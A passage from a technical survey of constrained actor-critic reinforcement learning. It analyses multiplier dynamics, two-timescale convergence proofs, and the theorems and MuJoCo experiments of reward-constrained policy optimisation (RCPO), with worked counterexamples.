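where V is the true value function. If the critic overestimates every state by the same amount, the bias is zero. It matters when the critic is too optimistic about the states that one action leads to and too pessimistic about those that another leads to.

Konda and Tsitsiklis remove the bias by having the critic estimate action values Q(s,a) using compatible features, which are the components ψ_i of ∇_θ log π_θ. The ith component of the gradient is E[Qψ_i]. The gradient therefore depends only on the projection of Q onto the span of the ψ_i, since the rest of Q is orthogonal to every ψ_i. This means the critic can supply the exact gradient even if its estimates of Q are poor.

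The critic still has to find that projection, which TD(0) generally does not, so Konda and Tsitsiklis use eligibility traces. If the traces do not decay and are reset whenever the system returns to a chosen state, the lower limit of the gradient's norm is zero with probability one. If the traces decay, a decay factor close enough to 1 brings the lower limit below any given ε > 0. Konda and Tsitsiklis also allow the critic more features than the ψ_i, partly to reduce the projection error when the traces decay.

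The other reason to add features is that the ψ_i can nearly vanish. In the two-action example, let the actor's parameter be x with p = 1/(1 + e^{−x}). Then ψ is 1 − p for the risky action and −p for the safe one, with mean square p(1 − p). At p = 0.001 this is about 0.001, so the critic gets almost no signal from ψ. The theorem excludes this by assuming that the spread of the critic's features stays above a fixed positive level for all θ. Since the features must also be bounded, the example satisfies the assumption only if p stays away from 0 and 1.

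Konda and Tsitsiklis also require the sum of (η_θ/η_v)^d to be finite for some d > 0, which is a stronger condition than the ratio tending to zero. A ratio of n^{−0.2} satisfies it with d = 6, but a ratio of 1/log n fails for every d because any power of log n grows more slowly than n.

A lower limit of zero means only that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, so θ may not converge. Even if θ converges, it may be at a saddle or on a plateau, because gradient ascent uses only the local slope. At λ = 0.5 the slope of L in x is 0.5p(1 − p), which is about 0.0005 at p = 0.001, although L is then about 0.5 below its maximum at p = 1. Noise usually drives the iterates away from saddles and minima, but proving this takes further assumptions about the noise. If the critic is biased, the actor settles where ∇_θL = −e. Panda and Bhatnagar (2024) therefore describe the limiting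 actor as a local maximum of a perturbed objective.

The natural gradient removes this plateau by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix E[ψψᵀ]. In the example, that matrix is the number p(1 − p), so the result is 1 − λ whatever the value of p. Ganesh, Mondal and colleagues (2025) use a natural actor-critic for average-reward CMDPs. They prove that it converges globally if the learner knows how fast the chain mixes, with an error and a constraint violation of order 1/√T after T steps, up to logarithms. For general policy parametrisations, the layered proofs show convergence only to stationary or locally optimal points.

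### The multiplier descends the dual function

On the slowest clock the actor has reached its best response θ*(λ), and the multiplier follows

dλ/dt = J_C(θ*(λ)) − α,

with a projection that keeps it between 0 and a cap λ_max. Both λ and the policy change along this equation, so it is not obvious that the equation descends anything. Start from the dual function d(λ) = L(θ*(λ),λ) and apply the chain rule:

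d′(λ) = ∇_θL(θ*(λ),λ) · dθ*/dλ + ∂L/∂λ = 0 − (J_C(θ*(λ)) − α).

The first term vanishes by the envelope theorem, since θ*(λ) maximises L and the gradient of L with respect to θ is therefore zero there. The multiplier's equation becomes dλ/dt = −d′(λ), and d falls at the rate (J_C − α)² until the cost equals the limit or λ reaches the edge of its interval. Since d is convex, any local minimum is also global.

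The entropy-smoothed version of the two-action example shows the cancellation. Its dual function is

d(λ) = 0.3λ + τ ln(1 + e^{(1−λ)/τ}),

and differentiating gives 0.3 − p*(λ), exactly the limit minus the cost. With τ = 0.1 the policy is very sensitive to the price near λ = 1, where p* falls by 2.5 per unit of λ. The slope of d there is still just 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

The chain rule requires θ* to be differentiable, which is hard to guarantee. Chow and colleagues follow Borkar's argument and use a version of the theorem by Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal that does not require this. If costs are bounded, changing λ by Δ changes L by at most |Δ| max|J_C − α| for every policy, so d, the maximum over policies, changes by no more than that. Hence d has a derivative almost everywhere and is the integral of that derivative, which equals ∂L/∂λ at the best response wherever it exists. *Algorithms for CVaR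 Optimization in MDPs* (2014) contains the same step, with a remark that the dual function is concave there because the paper minimises cost. At a kink, such as λ = 1 in the unsmoothed example, the slope jumps from −0.7 to 0.3 and the formula gives no single value.

In practice the actor is never exactly at its best response. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has an inequality for this case. Suppose that a policy θ† comes within ε of maximising L at λ₁. Then for every λ₂

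d(λ₂) ≥ d(λ₁) − (λ₂ − λ₁)(J_C(θ†) − α) − ε.

The proof takes one line, since d(λ₂) is at least L(θ†,λ₂) and L is linear in λ. Setting λ₂ = λ* and rearranging gives

(λ* − λ₁)(J_C(θ†) − α) ≥ d(λ₁) − d(λ*) − ε.

So the multiplier moves toward λ* whenever its error, measured as d(λ₁) − d(λ*), is larger than the actor's. In the two-action example at λ = 0.5, the multiplier's error is 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35. The actor's error is 0.5(1 − p), which is below 0.35 if p is above 0.3. A half-trained policy with p = 0.4 therefore pushes λ up, toward λ*, but one with p = 0.1 pushes it down. The closer λ is to λ*, the more accurate the actor must be to move λ in the right direction.

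If θ*(λ) is only a local maximum, the first term of the chain rule still vanishes, so the multiplier descends the Lagrangian's value at that maximum instead of d(λ). This value is also convex in λ for as long as the local maximum persists. But it can lie below d(λ), so its minimum need not be an upper bound on P*. The argument fails where the local maximum disappears or the best response is not unique.

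Critic bias, by contrast, keeps the multiplier from descending the dual function exactly, because at a point where ∇_θL = −e the chain rule leaves an extra term −e · dθ*/dλ. With a single constraint the multiplier still converges, because a solution of a one-variable equation dλ/dt = h(λ) cannot reverse direction and must approach a rest point within its bounded interval. With several constraints, λ is a vector and may cycle if its drift is not a gradient, so the proof relies more on the envelope theorem than it does with one constraint.

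At a rest point where the multiplier is strictly between 0 and its cap, J_C = α even if the critic is biased, because the multiplier's update uses the measured cost rather than V̂. A poor critic is therefore more likely to reduce reward there than to lead to a violation of the cost limit.

### A run that stops at the cap

The projected equation has three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the multiplier is zero and the cost is at or below the limit. In the second, the multiplier is strictly inside its interval and the cost is exactly at the limit. The third is a spurious equilibrium caused by capping the multiplier, where λ is at λ_max and the cost is still above the limit.

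A run is stuck at the cap if the logged λ stays at λ_max, or keeps returning to it, while the logged average cost remains above α. A brief visit to the cap early in training is harmless. Raising the cap and continuing the run helps to find the cause. If λ settles below the new cap with the cost at α, the old cap was too low. If λ climbs to the new cap and the cost hardly changes, a larger multiplier will not help. Either no policy in the class meets the limit, or the actor is stuck at a local maximum or on a plateau. Training on −c alone from several starting points gives some evidence about which is true, because finding a policy that meets the limit proves that the limit is attainable.

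A policy with some slack gives a cap that is high enough. Suppose that θ̄ satisfies J_C(θ̄) ≤ α − ζ for some ζ > 0. The minimum d(λ*) is at most d(0), the largest return without any constraint. It is also at least L(θ̄,λ*), which is at least J_R(θ̄) + λ*ζ. Therefore

λ* ≤ (max_θ J_R(θ) − J_R(θ̄))/ζ.

If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound on λ* is at most 1/ζ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) projects the multiplier onto the interval from 0 to 2/ζ, so the cap is larger than λ*. In the two-action example, the safe action has ζ = 0.3, so the bound is 3.3 and the cap is 6.7, while the true λ* is 1.

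This rule requires knowing ζ, and its bound concerns the global maximum of L. An actor at a local maximum may need a larger multiplier before its cost reaches α. Panda and Bhatnagar call their cap a large positive constant, but raising the cap also raises the bound on the penalised reward r − λc. In *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, that bound enters a condition that limits the actor's step relative to that of the average-reward estimate, so a higher cap forces a smaller actor step.

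### From tables to risk constraints

Borkar's proof covers long-run average costs with lookup tables, so the critic has no approximation error. In *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, Bhatnagar (2010) moved to discounted costs, several constraints and approximate values. The actor estimates its gradient by simultaneous perturbation (SPSA), which shifts all parameters at once by small random amounts and compares the resulting performance. This takes two evaluations in total, rather than the two per parameter needed when shifting them one at a time. Bhatnagar proves almost sure convergence to a locally optimal policy.

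Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, returned to average costs with a temporal-difference critic and a policy-gradient actor that learn online. The method again converges to a local optimum. In tests on routing in a multi-stage queueing network with limits on the average queue lengths, it converged to a point within the limits. Panda and Bhatnagar later analysed this average-cost setting for a finite number of samples. They showed that the squared gradient of L is at most ε at some point reached after on the order of ε^−2.5 samples, up to logarithmic factors.

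A limit on variance changes the actor's problem more than the multiplier's. In *Variance-constrained actor-critic algorithms for discounted and average reward MDPs*, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2016) maximise the mean return while keeping its variance below α. Variance includes the square of an expectation, so it is not an expected sum of per-step costs, and no fixed penalised reward r − λc turns the inner problem into an ordinary MDP. In the discounted case, the gradient involves the gradient of the value function at every state and requires samples from two different distributions. This rules out compatible features, so they use SPSA and a related method with Gaussian perturbations. In the average-reward case, they limit the long-run variance of the per-step reward, and compatible features work.

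Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh claim convergence to a local saddle point that satisfies the variance limit. This requires the multiplier to settle below its cap, by the argument about rest points. A global guarantee is unrealistic because finding the best policy under a variance limit is NP-hard in discounted MDPs, even with known transition probabilities. A finite CMDP with expected costs does not have this obstacle because it is a linear program. Guarantees for actor-critic methods there are local because of the policy class and the gradient method. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh also tested their algorithms on traffic signal control, in a system with about 10³² states. The risk-sensitive versions had higher average costs but lower variance than the risk-neutral ones.

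Chow and colleagues call their limit on the probability of a large cost a chance constraint. The average of the worst outcomes, which they limit in their other problem, is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). For a total cost Z and confidence level q,

CVaR_q(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)]/(1 − q) }.

If Z takes the values 1 to 10 with equal probability and q = 0.8, then ν = 8 gives 8 + 0.3/0.2 = 9.5, the average of the two worst costs, 9 and 10. The formula replaces a tail average with an ordinary expectation and one more parameter to learn. The cost accumulated so far affects how close an episode is to the tail, so Chow and colleagues add this running total to the state.

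Their CVaR actor-critic has four recursions, with ν updated on a timescale between the critic's and the actor's. For a fixed policy, the expression in braces is convex in ν, so the ν recursion is easier to analyse than the actor's. But the minimiser may not be unique. In the example, every ν between 8 and 9 gives the minimum of 9.5, so the fast equation has an interval of rest points, while the basic theorem assumes there is only one. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) also puts the multiplier on the slowest timescale and refers to Borkar for that step.

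| Work | Setting | Critic | Rates | Limit claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar | Average cost | Look-up table | 3 | Asymptotic convergence |
| Bhatnagar | Discounted cost, several constraints | TD with function approximation | 3 | Locally optimal policy |
| Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan | Average cost, online | TD with function approximation | 3 | Locally optimal solution |
| Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh | Variance limit, discounted or average reward | TD for mean and variance | 3 | Local saddle point within the limit |
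| Chow and colleagues | CVaR or chance constraint | TD on a state with running cost | 4 for CVaR, 3 for chance | Locally optimal policy |
| Panda and Bhatnagar (2023) | Average cost, finite samples | TD(0) with linear features | 3 | Approximate stationary point of L |

### When the actor is faster than the critic

In all these methods, the critic settles before the actor moves, imitating policy iteration, which evaluates each policy completely before improving it. In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) swap the two step sizes and show that the resulting algorithm also converges. They compare the standard order to a game in which the slower player leads and the faster one responds, so the swap makes the critic the leader.

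With the value estimate V frozen, the actor shifts probability toward the actions with the largest expected r + γV(s′), until it chooses the best of them in each state almost always. On the slow clock V then follows

dV(s)/dt = max_a E[r + γV(s′)] − V(s).

This is a continuous form of value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each V(s) with the maximum on the right. Each update multiplies the largest difference between any two value functions by at most γ, so V converges to the optimal values from any start. The actor takes the place of the exact maximisation in Q-learning, which can be hard when there are many actions.

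With tables for both policy and values, the limit is globally optimal up to an error ε. This error arises because the policy parameters are bounded by θ₀, while a softmax policy, whose probabilities are proportional to exponentials of its parameters, needs infinite parameters to choose one action with certainty. With six actions and θ₀ = 5, the best action gets a probability of about 0.9998. For rewards of size at most 1, the bound of Bhatnagar and colleagues on the loss in value is then about 0.05 at γ = 0.9 but 4.5 at γ = 0.99, so a longer horizon requires larger parameters. In their experiments, critic-actor was about as accurate as actor-critic and took about as much computing time.

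When the actor updates faster than the critic, the critic equation is no longer linear. The policy changes with v, so A and b become functions of v instead of staying fixed as they do with a slow actor, and negative definiteness no longer proves that v converges. Bhatnagar and colleagues reply that neural-network critics are nonlinear anyway. Panda and Bhatnagar's 2024 paper keeps linear features and allows the actor several local maxima for each v. The critic then follows a differential inclusion, with one possible direction for each maximum, and converges to an attractor of that inclusion.

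A constraint adds the multiplier as the slowest variable, as before. It responds only to the settled policy, so the envelope argument does not depend on which of the other two settled first. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, the 2025 paper with the condition on the actor's step, introduced such a method with a natural-gradient actor. Its step sizes are proportional to

√ln(n+1)/(n+1)^ν for the actor, 1/(n+1)^ν for the critic, and 1/(n+1)^β for the multiplier, with 0.5 ≤ ν < β ≤ 1.

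Ignoring constants, the actor's step size is smaller than the critic's by a factor of only √(log n) after n steps. The ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's is about 1/3.7 after a million steps and 1/5.3 after 10¹². This ratio tends to zero, but too slowly to satisfy Konda and Tsitsiklis's summability condition, because the sum of its d-th powers diverges for any d > 0.

The stated sample complexity is of order ε^−2 up to logarithmic factors, compared with ε^−2.5 for the constrained actor-critic of 2023, but the two figures measure different things. The newer one is the number of samples needed for the critic's mean squared error, averaged over the run, to be at most ε. It does not directly bound the loss of reward or the violation of the constraint. The best rate also requires ν = 0.5 and β = 1, whereas the Robbins–Monro conditions require ν > 0.5. At ν = 0.51 these conditions hold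 and the same bounds give ε^−2.04. Choosing ν closer to 0.5 brings the rate as close to ε^−2 as desired while still satisfying the conditions.

A more serious problem is that all the finite-time theorems in that paper assume a condition that, as written, can hold only for a policy with one parameter. With Ψ = ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s), the condition requires xᵀΨΨᵀx to be at least a fixed positive multiple of |x|² for every state, action and vector x. If the actor has two or more parameters, some nonzero x is orthogonal to Ψ, which makes xᵀΨΨᵀx zero. Averaging ΨΨᵀ over states and actions gives the Fisher matrix, which can satisfy such a bound, but the proofs would have to work with that weaker condition.

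The experiments do not depend on this assumption. On three simulated safety tasks, each with a cost limit of 0.2 and ten random seeds, the constrained natural critic-actor earned the most reward on two and came close on the other. Every algorithm met the cost limit on two of the tasks. On the remaining task, in which a four-legged robot moves in a circle, only the constrained natural actor-critic exceeded the limit.

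## Reward-constrained policy optimisation: the algorithm, its theorems and its experiments

RCPO applied the layered proof to deep reinforcement learning, and to constraints that the usual critic cannot evaluate. Tessler and colleagues wanted to limit quantities such as the average torque on a robot's motors or the probability that a rover crashes. A critic learns from single transitions by using the relation behind the temporal-difference error, called a Bellman equation, in which the next state's value has the constant weight γ. An average has no such equation. With n steps of the episode left, the average cost from state s onwards satisfies

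average(s) = E[ c/n + (1 − 1/n) average(s′) ],

so the weight on the next state depends on n instead of being a constant γ. If the robot can fall and end the episode early, n is not even known in advance.

A failure probability F is a milder case. If a failure has cost 1, F satisfies the Bellman equation F(s) = E[c + F(s′)], with γ = 1. But RCPO's critic estimates reward and cost together using a single γ below 1, so it cannot learn F either.

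Without a critic, the algorithm would wait until the episode ends, compute the return R and the constraint value C, and weight every ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) in the episode by R − λC. This gradient estimate is unbiased but noisy, because every action gets credit or blame for the whole episode. Waiting for the episode to end also gives up the main advantage of actor-critic methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update changes the policy). These methods update from a few steps of data and use the critic to estimate the rest of the return.

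### The guiding penalty and the algorithm

Tessler and colleagues train the actor and critic on a substitute that does have a Bellman equation, the discounted sum of the per-step costs. They call it the guiding penalty. Its expected value is

J_γ(θ) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ].

The critic then estimates the value of the penalised reward r − λc, and the actor performs gradient ascent on J_R − λJ_γ. The multiplier update uses the original constraint, measured over complete episodes, rather than the substitute. In the torque task, c is the torque at one step and C is the average torque over the episode.

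The template works as follows:

1. Set λ = 0, choose initial θ and v, and choose step sizes with η_λ < η_θ < η_v.
2. Draw a starting state and run the policy for an episode of T steps, recording each reward and cost.
3. After every step, form the target r − λc + γV̂(s′;v) and move v to reduce the squared difference between the target and V̂(s;v).
4. After the same step, move θ along the policy gradient of the penalised value, then project θ onto a fixed bounded set.
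5. At the end of the episode, add η_λ(J_C − α) to λ, project λ onto the interval from 0 to λ_max, and return to step 2.

The printed template evaluates V̂ in the target at the current state s instead of the next state s′. This is evidently a misprint, since the recursion in the proof uses s′. The algorithm updates the multiplier once per episode and the actor T times, so the multiplier is slower than the actor by an extra factor of T.

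The paper also gives a version for advantage actor-critic (A2C), which updates from short segments of an episode. It computes the penalised return R backwards through each segment, starting from the critic's estimate if the episode has not finished and replacing R with r − λc + γR at each step. The actor's step is proportional to R − V̂(s;v). When an episode ends, the algorithm changes λ by the measured violation and sets it to zero if it has become negative. This version has no cap on λ and no projection of θ, although the proofs use both.

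The substitution changes what λ means. With γ = 0.99, a constant cost of x per step has a discounted sum of 100x and an average of x, so a multiplier of 0.1 in RCPO penalises average torque about as strongly as a multiplier of 10 would in L. λ also no longer measures the rate at which loosening α would increase the achievable reward, because the actor doesn't trade reward against J_C.

### Two theorems with different conclusions

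Theorem 1 concerns an actor θ and a multiplier λ that follow sampled gradients of the same Lagrangian L, without a critic. Under the usual two-timescale conditions on step sizes, stability and noise, (θ,λ) converges with probability one to a fixed point. This point is described as a local minimum in the theorem but as a local saddle point in its proof. The saddle point is the sensible reading, since the updates to θ increase L and those to λ decrease it.

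Tessler and colleagues also prove a lemma that the fixed point is feasible (J_C ≤ α) if returns are bounded and every local minimum of J_C is feasible. They describe the condition on local minima as the minimal requirement for a gradient method with a general constraint.

Theorem 2 covers RCPO itself, with its critic and guiding penalty. It assumes that every local minimum of J_γ satisfies the original constraint and shows that the actor, critic and multiplier converge with probability one to a feasible fixed point. The theorem does not establish that this point is a saddle point or that its reward is even locally optimal.

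Later accounts can blur the difference. For example, *Design Optimization of Nuclear Fusion Reactor through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes RCPO as a search for a saddle point of the Lagrangian that is a high-performing feasible solution.

### Why the limit need not be a saddle point

At a saddle point of L inside the permitted range, ∇J_R = λ∇J_C and J_C = α. RCPO's multiplier also stops where J_C = α, but its actor stops where ∇J_R = λ∇J_γ. The two gradient conditions agree only if ∇J_γ and ∇J_C point in the same direction at the limit.

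Suppose a robot makes two pushes, and discounting halves the weight of the second. A push of strength x gives a reward of x − x²/2 and has a cost of x, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. RCPO's actor discounts reward and cost alike, so for each push it maximises x − x²/2 − λx and sets x = 1 − λ. The multiplier converges to 0.5, which makes both pushes 0.5 and the return 0.5625. The best policy that satisfies the constraint has strengths 2/3 and 1/3 and a return of about 0.583, because the return gives more weight to the first push while the average cost weights both equally. At the point where RCPO converges, ∇J_R is (0.5, 0.25) and ∇J_C is (0.5, 0.5). Since ∇J_R is not a multiple of ∇J_C, the point is not stationary for L at any λ.

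Whether this is a fault depends on why the reward is discounted. If γ is only a computational convenience and the real aim is to maximise total reward, RCPO's equal pushes are better, with a total of 0.75 against 0.72.

The envelope argument for the multiplier also fails, because ∇_θL isn't zero at the point where the actor converges. The multiplier therefore no longer descends the dual function, and it may move away from the value that would solve the constrained problem.

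The same arrangement exists outside reinforcement learning. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, train classifiers under limits on counts, such as a minimum share of positive predictions. Counts have zero gradient almost everywhere, so they update the classifier's parameters using a smooth proxy and the multipliers using the actual counts. They treat this as a two-player game that is not zero-sum, because the players have different payoffs. Finding a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, is believed to be computationally hard in such games. They prove their guarantee for a weaker equilibrium, and for a randomised mixture of classifiers rather than the final one. The guarantee also requires a more elaborate multiplier update than RCPO's gradient step.

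The proxy method requires each proxy to be an upper bound on the true constraint, and a discounted sum is not always an upper bound on an average. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the average gives every step a weight of 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight in the discounted sum falls below 0.001 after about 690 steps, so costs incurred after that add less to the discounted sum than to the average. Even with valid proxies, the guarantee in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018), the earlier paper on this method, compares the result only with solutions that satisfy the proxy constraints.

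### What the assumption on the guiding penalty buys

Tessler and colleagues justify the assumption in Theorem 2 with the example of a policy that applies no torque, which minimises both J_C and J_γ. If gradient descent can reach this policy from any θ, the guiding penalty leads to a feasible policy, though not necessarily one that earns much reward.

Suppose an agent chooses between two manoeuvres, and the total cost of an episode must not exceed 1.5. Manoeuvre A has a reward of 0.9 and an immediate cost of 1. Manoeuvre B has a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, but its cost comes 138 steps later, when a discount factor of 0.99 has reduced that cost's weight to a quarter. The guiding penalty is therefore 1 for A and 0.5 for B. B minimises this penalty but exceeds the limit, so the assumption fails. B also has the higher penalised return at every value of the multiplier λ, since 1 − 0.5λ is always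 greater than 0.9 − λ. The actor therefore never switches from B to A, and λ rises forever.

If we add an option C with zero reward and zero cost, C is the only minimum of the guiding penalty, so the assumption holds. The actor chooses B until λ reaches 2, then mixes B and C, with a small entropy bonus to keep the mixture stable. It meets the limit by choosing B three-quarters of the time, for a reward of about 0.75. Choosing A and B equally often also meets the limit and gives a higher reward of 0.95.

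### Gaps in the proofs

The paper sketches both proofs and refers to Borkar's textbook for the full two-timescale argument. Some of the errors are easy to repair. The multiplier's differential equation lacks a minus sign, and the last lines of the first proof have λ converging to a function of θ, when in fact the fast actor converges to a function of λ. The second mistake probably comes from Borkar's notation, which uses λ for the map from the slow variable to the fast equilibrium.

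A more serious gap is that both proofs implicitly assume the actor has a single limit, θ(λ), at each fixed λ. Borkar's theorem requires a unique, stable and Lipschitz best response, but none of the paper's numbered assumptions guarantees one, and a neural-network policy is unlikely to have one.

The proof's only argument for the critic's convergence is that the temporal-difference operator is a contraction. This operator, which replaces V with E[r − λc + γV(s′)], shrinks the distance between any two value functions by a factor of γ. A critic with limited capacity must then project the result onto the nearest function it can represent. For a linear critic, those functions form a flat space, and projection onto a flat space never increases distances. The functions that a neural network can represent form a curved set, where two nearby targets can have nearest points that are far apart. The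 combined step therefore need not be a contraction, and temporal-difference learning with a nonlinear critic can diverge.

Tessler and colleagues describe their proof as similar in essence to Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's, which does treat this step carefully. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh assume a linear critic with linearly independent features, prove that the projected operator is a contraction, and keep λ below a finite cap. The RCPO proof doesn't require a linear critic or a finite cap on λ.

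The most serious problem comes from removing the cap on the multiplier λ. If λ settles below its cap, the policy is feasible whether or not the assumptions about local minima hold. Those assumptions are meant to rule out a multiplier that keeps rising, and according to the proofs, only feasible stationary points remain as the cap λ_max goes to infinity. But the convergence argument assumes boundedness, so without the cap the theorem applies only if something else keeps λ bounded.

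The local-minimum assumption does not supply that reason. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, and consider a single decision with

J_R = θ, J_C = J_γ = (1 + θ³)/2 and α = 0.25.

A policy can achieve this by earning a reward of 1 with probability (1 + θ)/2 and −1 otherwise, and independently incurring a cost of 1 with probability (1 + θ³)/2. The only local minimum of the cost is at θ = −1, where the cost is zero, so both theorems' assumptions about local minima hold. The slope of L in θ is 1 − 1.5λθ². At λ = 0 the slope is 1, so the actor first climbs to θ = 1. Once λ exceeds 2/3, the actor follows the local maximum of L at θ = √(2/(3λ)). As λ grows, θ approaches zero but stays positive, so the cost stays above 0.5, which is twice the limit, and λ rises forever.

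The actor gets trapped near θ = 0, where the cost curve is flat but has no minimum. To exclude such points, Tessler and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Lee and colleagues that gradient descent almost surely avoids saddle points. That result requires each saddle to have a direction of strictly negative curvature, which this one lacks. It also assumes a fixed objective, but here the objective keeps changing with λ. The example also has two limits for each λ above 2/3, because an actor that starts close enough to −1 stays there.

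An actor that found the global maximum of L would jump to θ = −1 when λ passed 8/3. Cotter and colleagues show that if the inner solver comes close to the global optimum and some solution satisfies the constraints with a margin, a large enough finite cap on λ makes the average solution nearly feasible. In the example, rewards span a range of 2 and the margin is 0.25, so their bound on the average multiplier is about 8. No finite cap makes the average solution nearly feasible with the local actor.

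Tessler and colleagues discuss what happens when their assumptions fail. If some local minimum of J_C is infeasible, they expect convergence only to a stationary point that may violate the limit. The constraint then acts as a regulariser, and λ_max limits its strength. If some local minimum of J_γ is infeasible, they warn against using the guiding penalty and suggest estimating the gradient of the original constraint by Monte Carlo, which has higher variance and needs more samples. The cubic example has the first of these outcomes even though it meets both assumptions.

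### The rover and the six robots

The first experiment compares RCPO with the Monte Carlo baseline. A rover crosses a grid from the top left corner to the top right, and shorter routes pass more rocks. The rover moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.95 and randomly otherwise. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, and hitting a rock ends the episode. The limit on the crash probability is 0.01 in one version and 0.5 in the other. Both methods use A2C, but the Monte Carlo baseline optimises the Lagrangian directly from complete episodes.

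In the learning curves, RCPO converged faster and with less variance at both limits. This is good evidence for the value of a critic but a weak test of the guiding penalty, because a crash happens at most once per episode and discounting reduces its weight only somewhat (a crash at step 50 still has a weight of 0.61). The evaluations used 1,024 episodes each, so at a true crash rate of 1% the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether a policy is just inside the stricter limit.

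The second experiment trains six walking or swimming robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator with PPO and a limit of 25% on average torque. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with four fixed multipliers, running each for a million samples. The table gives final torque and reward.

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 37.4%, 65.1 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
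| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 28.4%, 3198.9 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 31.4%, 1768.2 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.1%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 40.8%, 2462.3 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 35.9%, 1233.5 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

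RCPO ended within the limit on three tasks and slightly above it on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Tessler and colleagues call all six results feasible or nearly so. They say that on every task except Walker2d, RCPO performed better than the fixed multipliers that met the limit, but add that the comparison on Hopper is unclear. On Walker2d, training with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's reward.

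The results support the claim that a fixed multiplier is hard to choose without tuning. A multiplier of 0.1 left HalfCheetah with no reward, but it gave Humanoid its highest reward and did not bring its torque below the limit. The results don't show that RCPO beats a well-tuned fixed multiplier, because the tested values jump from 0.00001 to 0.1, a factor of 10,000. On HalfCheetah, torque falls from 40.8% to 13.87% between those two values, and a multiplier in between might have done as well as RCPO.

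The proofs treat the actor as being at its best response to the multiplier, and the fixed-multiplier runs also allow a check on this. If θ₁ maximises J_R − λ₁J_γ and θ₂ maximises J_R − λ₂J_γ with λ₂ > λ₁, adding the two optimality inequalities gives J_γ(θ₂) ≤ J_γ(θ₁), so discounted torque should never rise with λ. However, average torque rose from 30.4% to 37.4% on Swimmer when λ went from 0 to 0.00001, and on Humanoid it was higher at λ = 100 than at zero. The difference between average and discounted torque might explain part of this, but more likely the actors were still far from their best responses after a million samples.

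A multiplier of 100 also did not produce the zero-torque policy that is supposed to make the theorem's assumption plausible. Final torque at that setting ranged from 2.4% to 30.5%. Some of this torque may come from exploration, since the policy samples its torques from a Gaussian distribution and the experiments report performance during training. On Humanoid, though, torque exceeded the limit under the heaviest penalty tested.

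On Ant, RCPO's torque was 15.2%. The multiplier λ can have converged at that torque only if it is zero, because any positive λ would still be falling. Yet Ant trained with λ = 0 from the start used 36.7%. Either RCPO had not converged, or its actor had settled at a local maximum that it would keep even without a penalty.

### What the runs say about the theorem

Theorem 2 describes a limit under shrinking step sizes, so a finite run can't refute it by ending at 26.7% or confirm it by ending at 24%. The experiments also differ from the theorem's setting. The rover's actor and critic share most of their network, so the critic can't converge while the actor stays fixed, and the learning rates don't follow the assumed schedules.

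*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an independent reproduction published in ICLR Blogposts, repeated the HalfCheetah task with another implementation of PPO. It reported results comparable to the original, although its multiplier had a higher learning rate than its policy, and its actor and critic shared one rate. Good results on this task therefore do not require separated rates in the prescribed order, and are not evidence that the theorem explains them.

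The penalty also had a much weaker effect in the reproduction. A fixed λ of 1 gave a torque of 0.39 and a reward of about 1,500, whereas the original had a torque of 13.87% and almost no reward at a λ of only 0.1. ICLR Blogposts suggest that PPO's clipping of policy updates may be responsible, but it is doubtful that this explains the difference, because the original experiments also used PPO.

The claim that RCPO is indifferent to the scale of the reward holds in the limit but can fail badly in a run of fixed length. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the required λ by ten and leaves the limiting policy unchanged. But λ starts at zero and moves at a speed set by the constraint violation, so it takes about ten times as long to reach the required value.

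### An extension to downside risk

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, use the RCPO framework to limit losses without penalising unusually good outcomes. They measure risk by the lower partial moment E[max(0, τ − G)], the expected amount by which the return G falls short of a target τ. This measure has no Bellman equation because the maximum applies to the whole return. However, the shortfall of a sum is at most the sum of the shortfalls, so they split the target into per-step targets τ_R and use max(0, τ_R − r) as the cost of a step with reward r. The expected discounted sum of these costs has an ordinary Bellman equation and is never below the true risk.

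A policy that keeps this bound within the limit therefore keeps the risk within it too, whereas constraining the discounted torque in RCPO does not guarantee that the average torque meets its limit. However, the bound can be overly conservative. Without discounting, rewards of 0 and 2 against per-step targets of 1 meet the total target exactly, but the bound still includes a shortfall of 1.

Spooner and Savani also replace the ordinary gradient with the natural gradient. They train separate critics for reward and risk, with weights w_q and w_ϱ, on the compatible features that make the gradient exact. The actor's update is then

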